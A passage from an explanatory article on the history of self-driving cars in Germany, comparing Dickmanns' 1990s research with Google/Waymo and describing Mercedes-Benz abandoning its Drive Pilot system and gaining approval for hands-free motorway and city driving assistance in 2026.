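If Daimler-Benz had continued with Dickmanns in 1996, it would have had to pay for about fourteen years of research before it could sell the result. Google started in 2009 with much better computers, laser scanners and maps, and it still took eight years before its cars could drive without test drivers in one area. The American cars also used a different method, so the United States did not simply adopt a German technology. If Germany missed an opportunity, it was more likely in the years after the DARPA races, when the necessary parts had become available and an American company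 was willing to spend heavily on them.

Mercedes-Benz's recent experience also shows that being early can bring little benefit. In late 2021 its Drive Pilot became the first system approved in Germany that let drivers take their eyes off the road, a few months after Honda had started selling one in Japan. It worked only in slow motorway traffic, by day, in good weather and on mapped roads. Few customers used it, and the company left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said that launching a technology first does not mean it meets customers' needs.

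Mercedes-Benz has gone back to systems that leave the driver responsible and require them to be ready to take over at any time. Its new motorway system, announced for Germany for the end of 2026, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, the speed that VaMP and VITA-2 reached near Paris in 1994. It can start to overtake without the driver's approval, which VaMP needed. BMW has offered hands-free motorway driving in Germany since 2023, but Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Zuerst in Stuttgart* (2026) calls Mercedes-Benz the first manufacturer to combine it with guidance through city traffic.

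*Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) reports that the German motor transport authority approved the city part, which can turn at junctions and stop at traffic lights, on 20 November 2026. Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich can try it from December. Mercedes-Benz developed it with the American chip company Nvidia and introduced it first in China and North America, according to La Rocco's *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*.

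The gap is much wider for driverless taxis. Waymo's cars carry passengers through San Francisco and other American cities with nobody at the wheel, while Mercedes-Benz is still testing S-Class prototypes in Abu Dhabi with software from the Chinese company Momenta. Burzer does not expect Mercedes-Benz to mass-produce driverless cars until after 2030.
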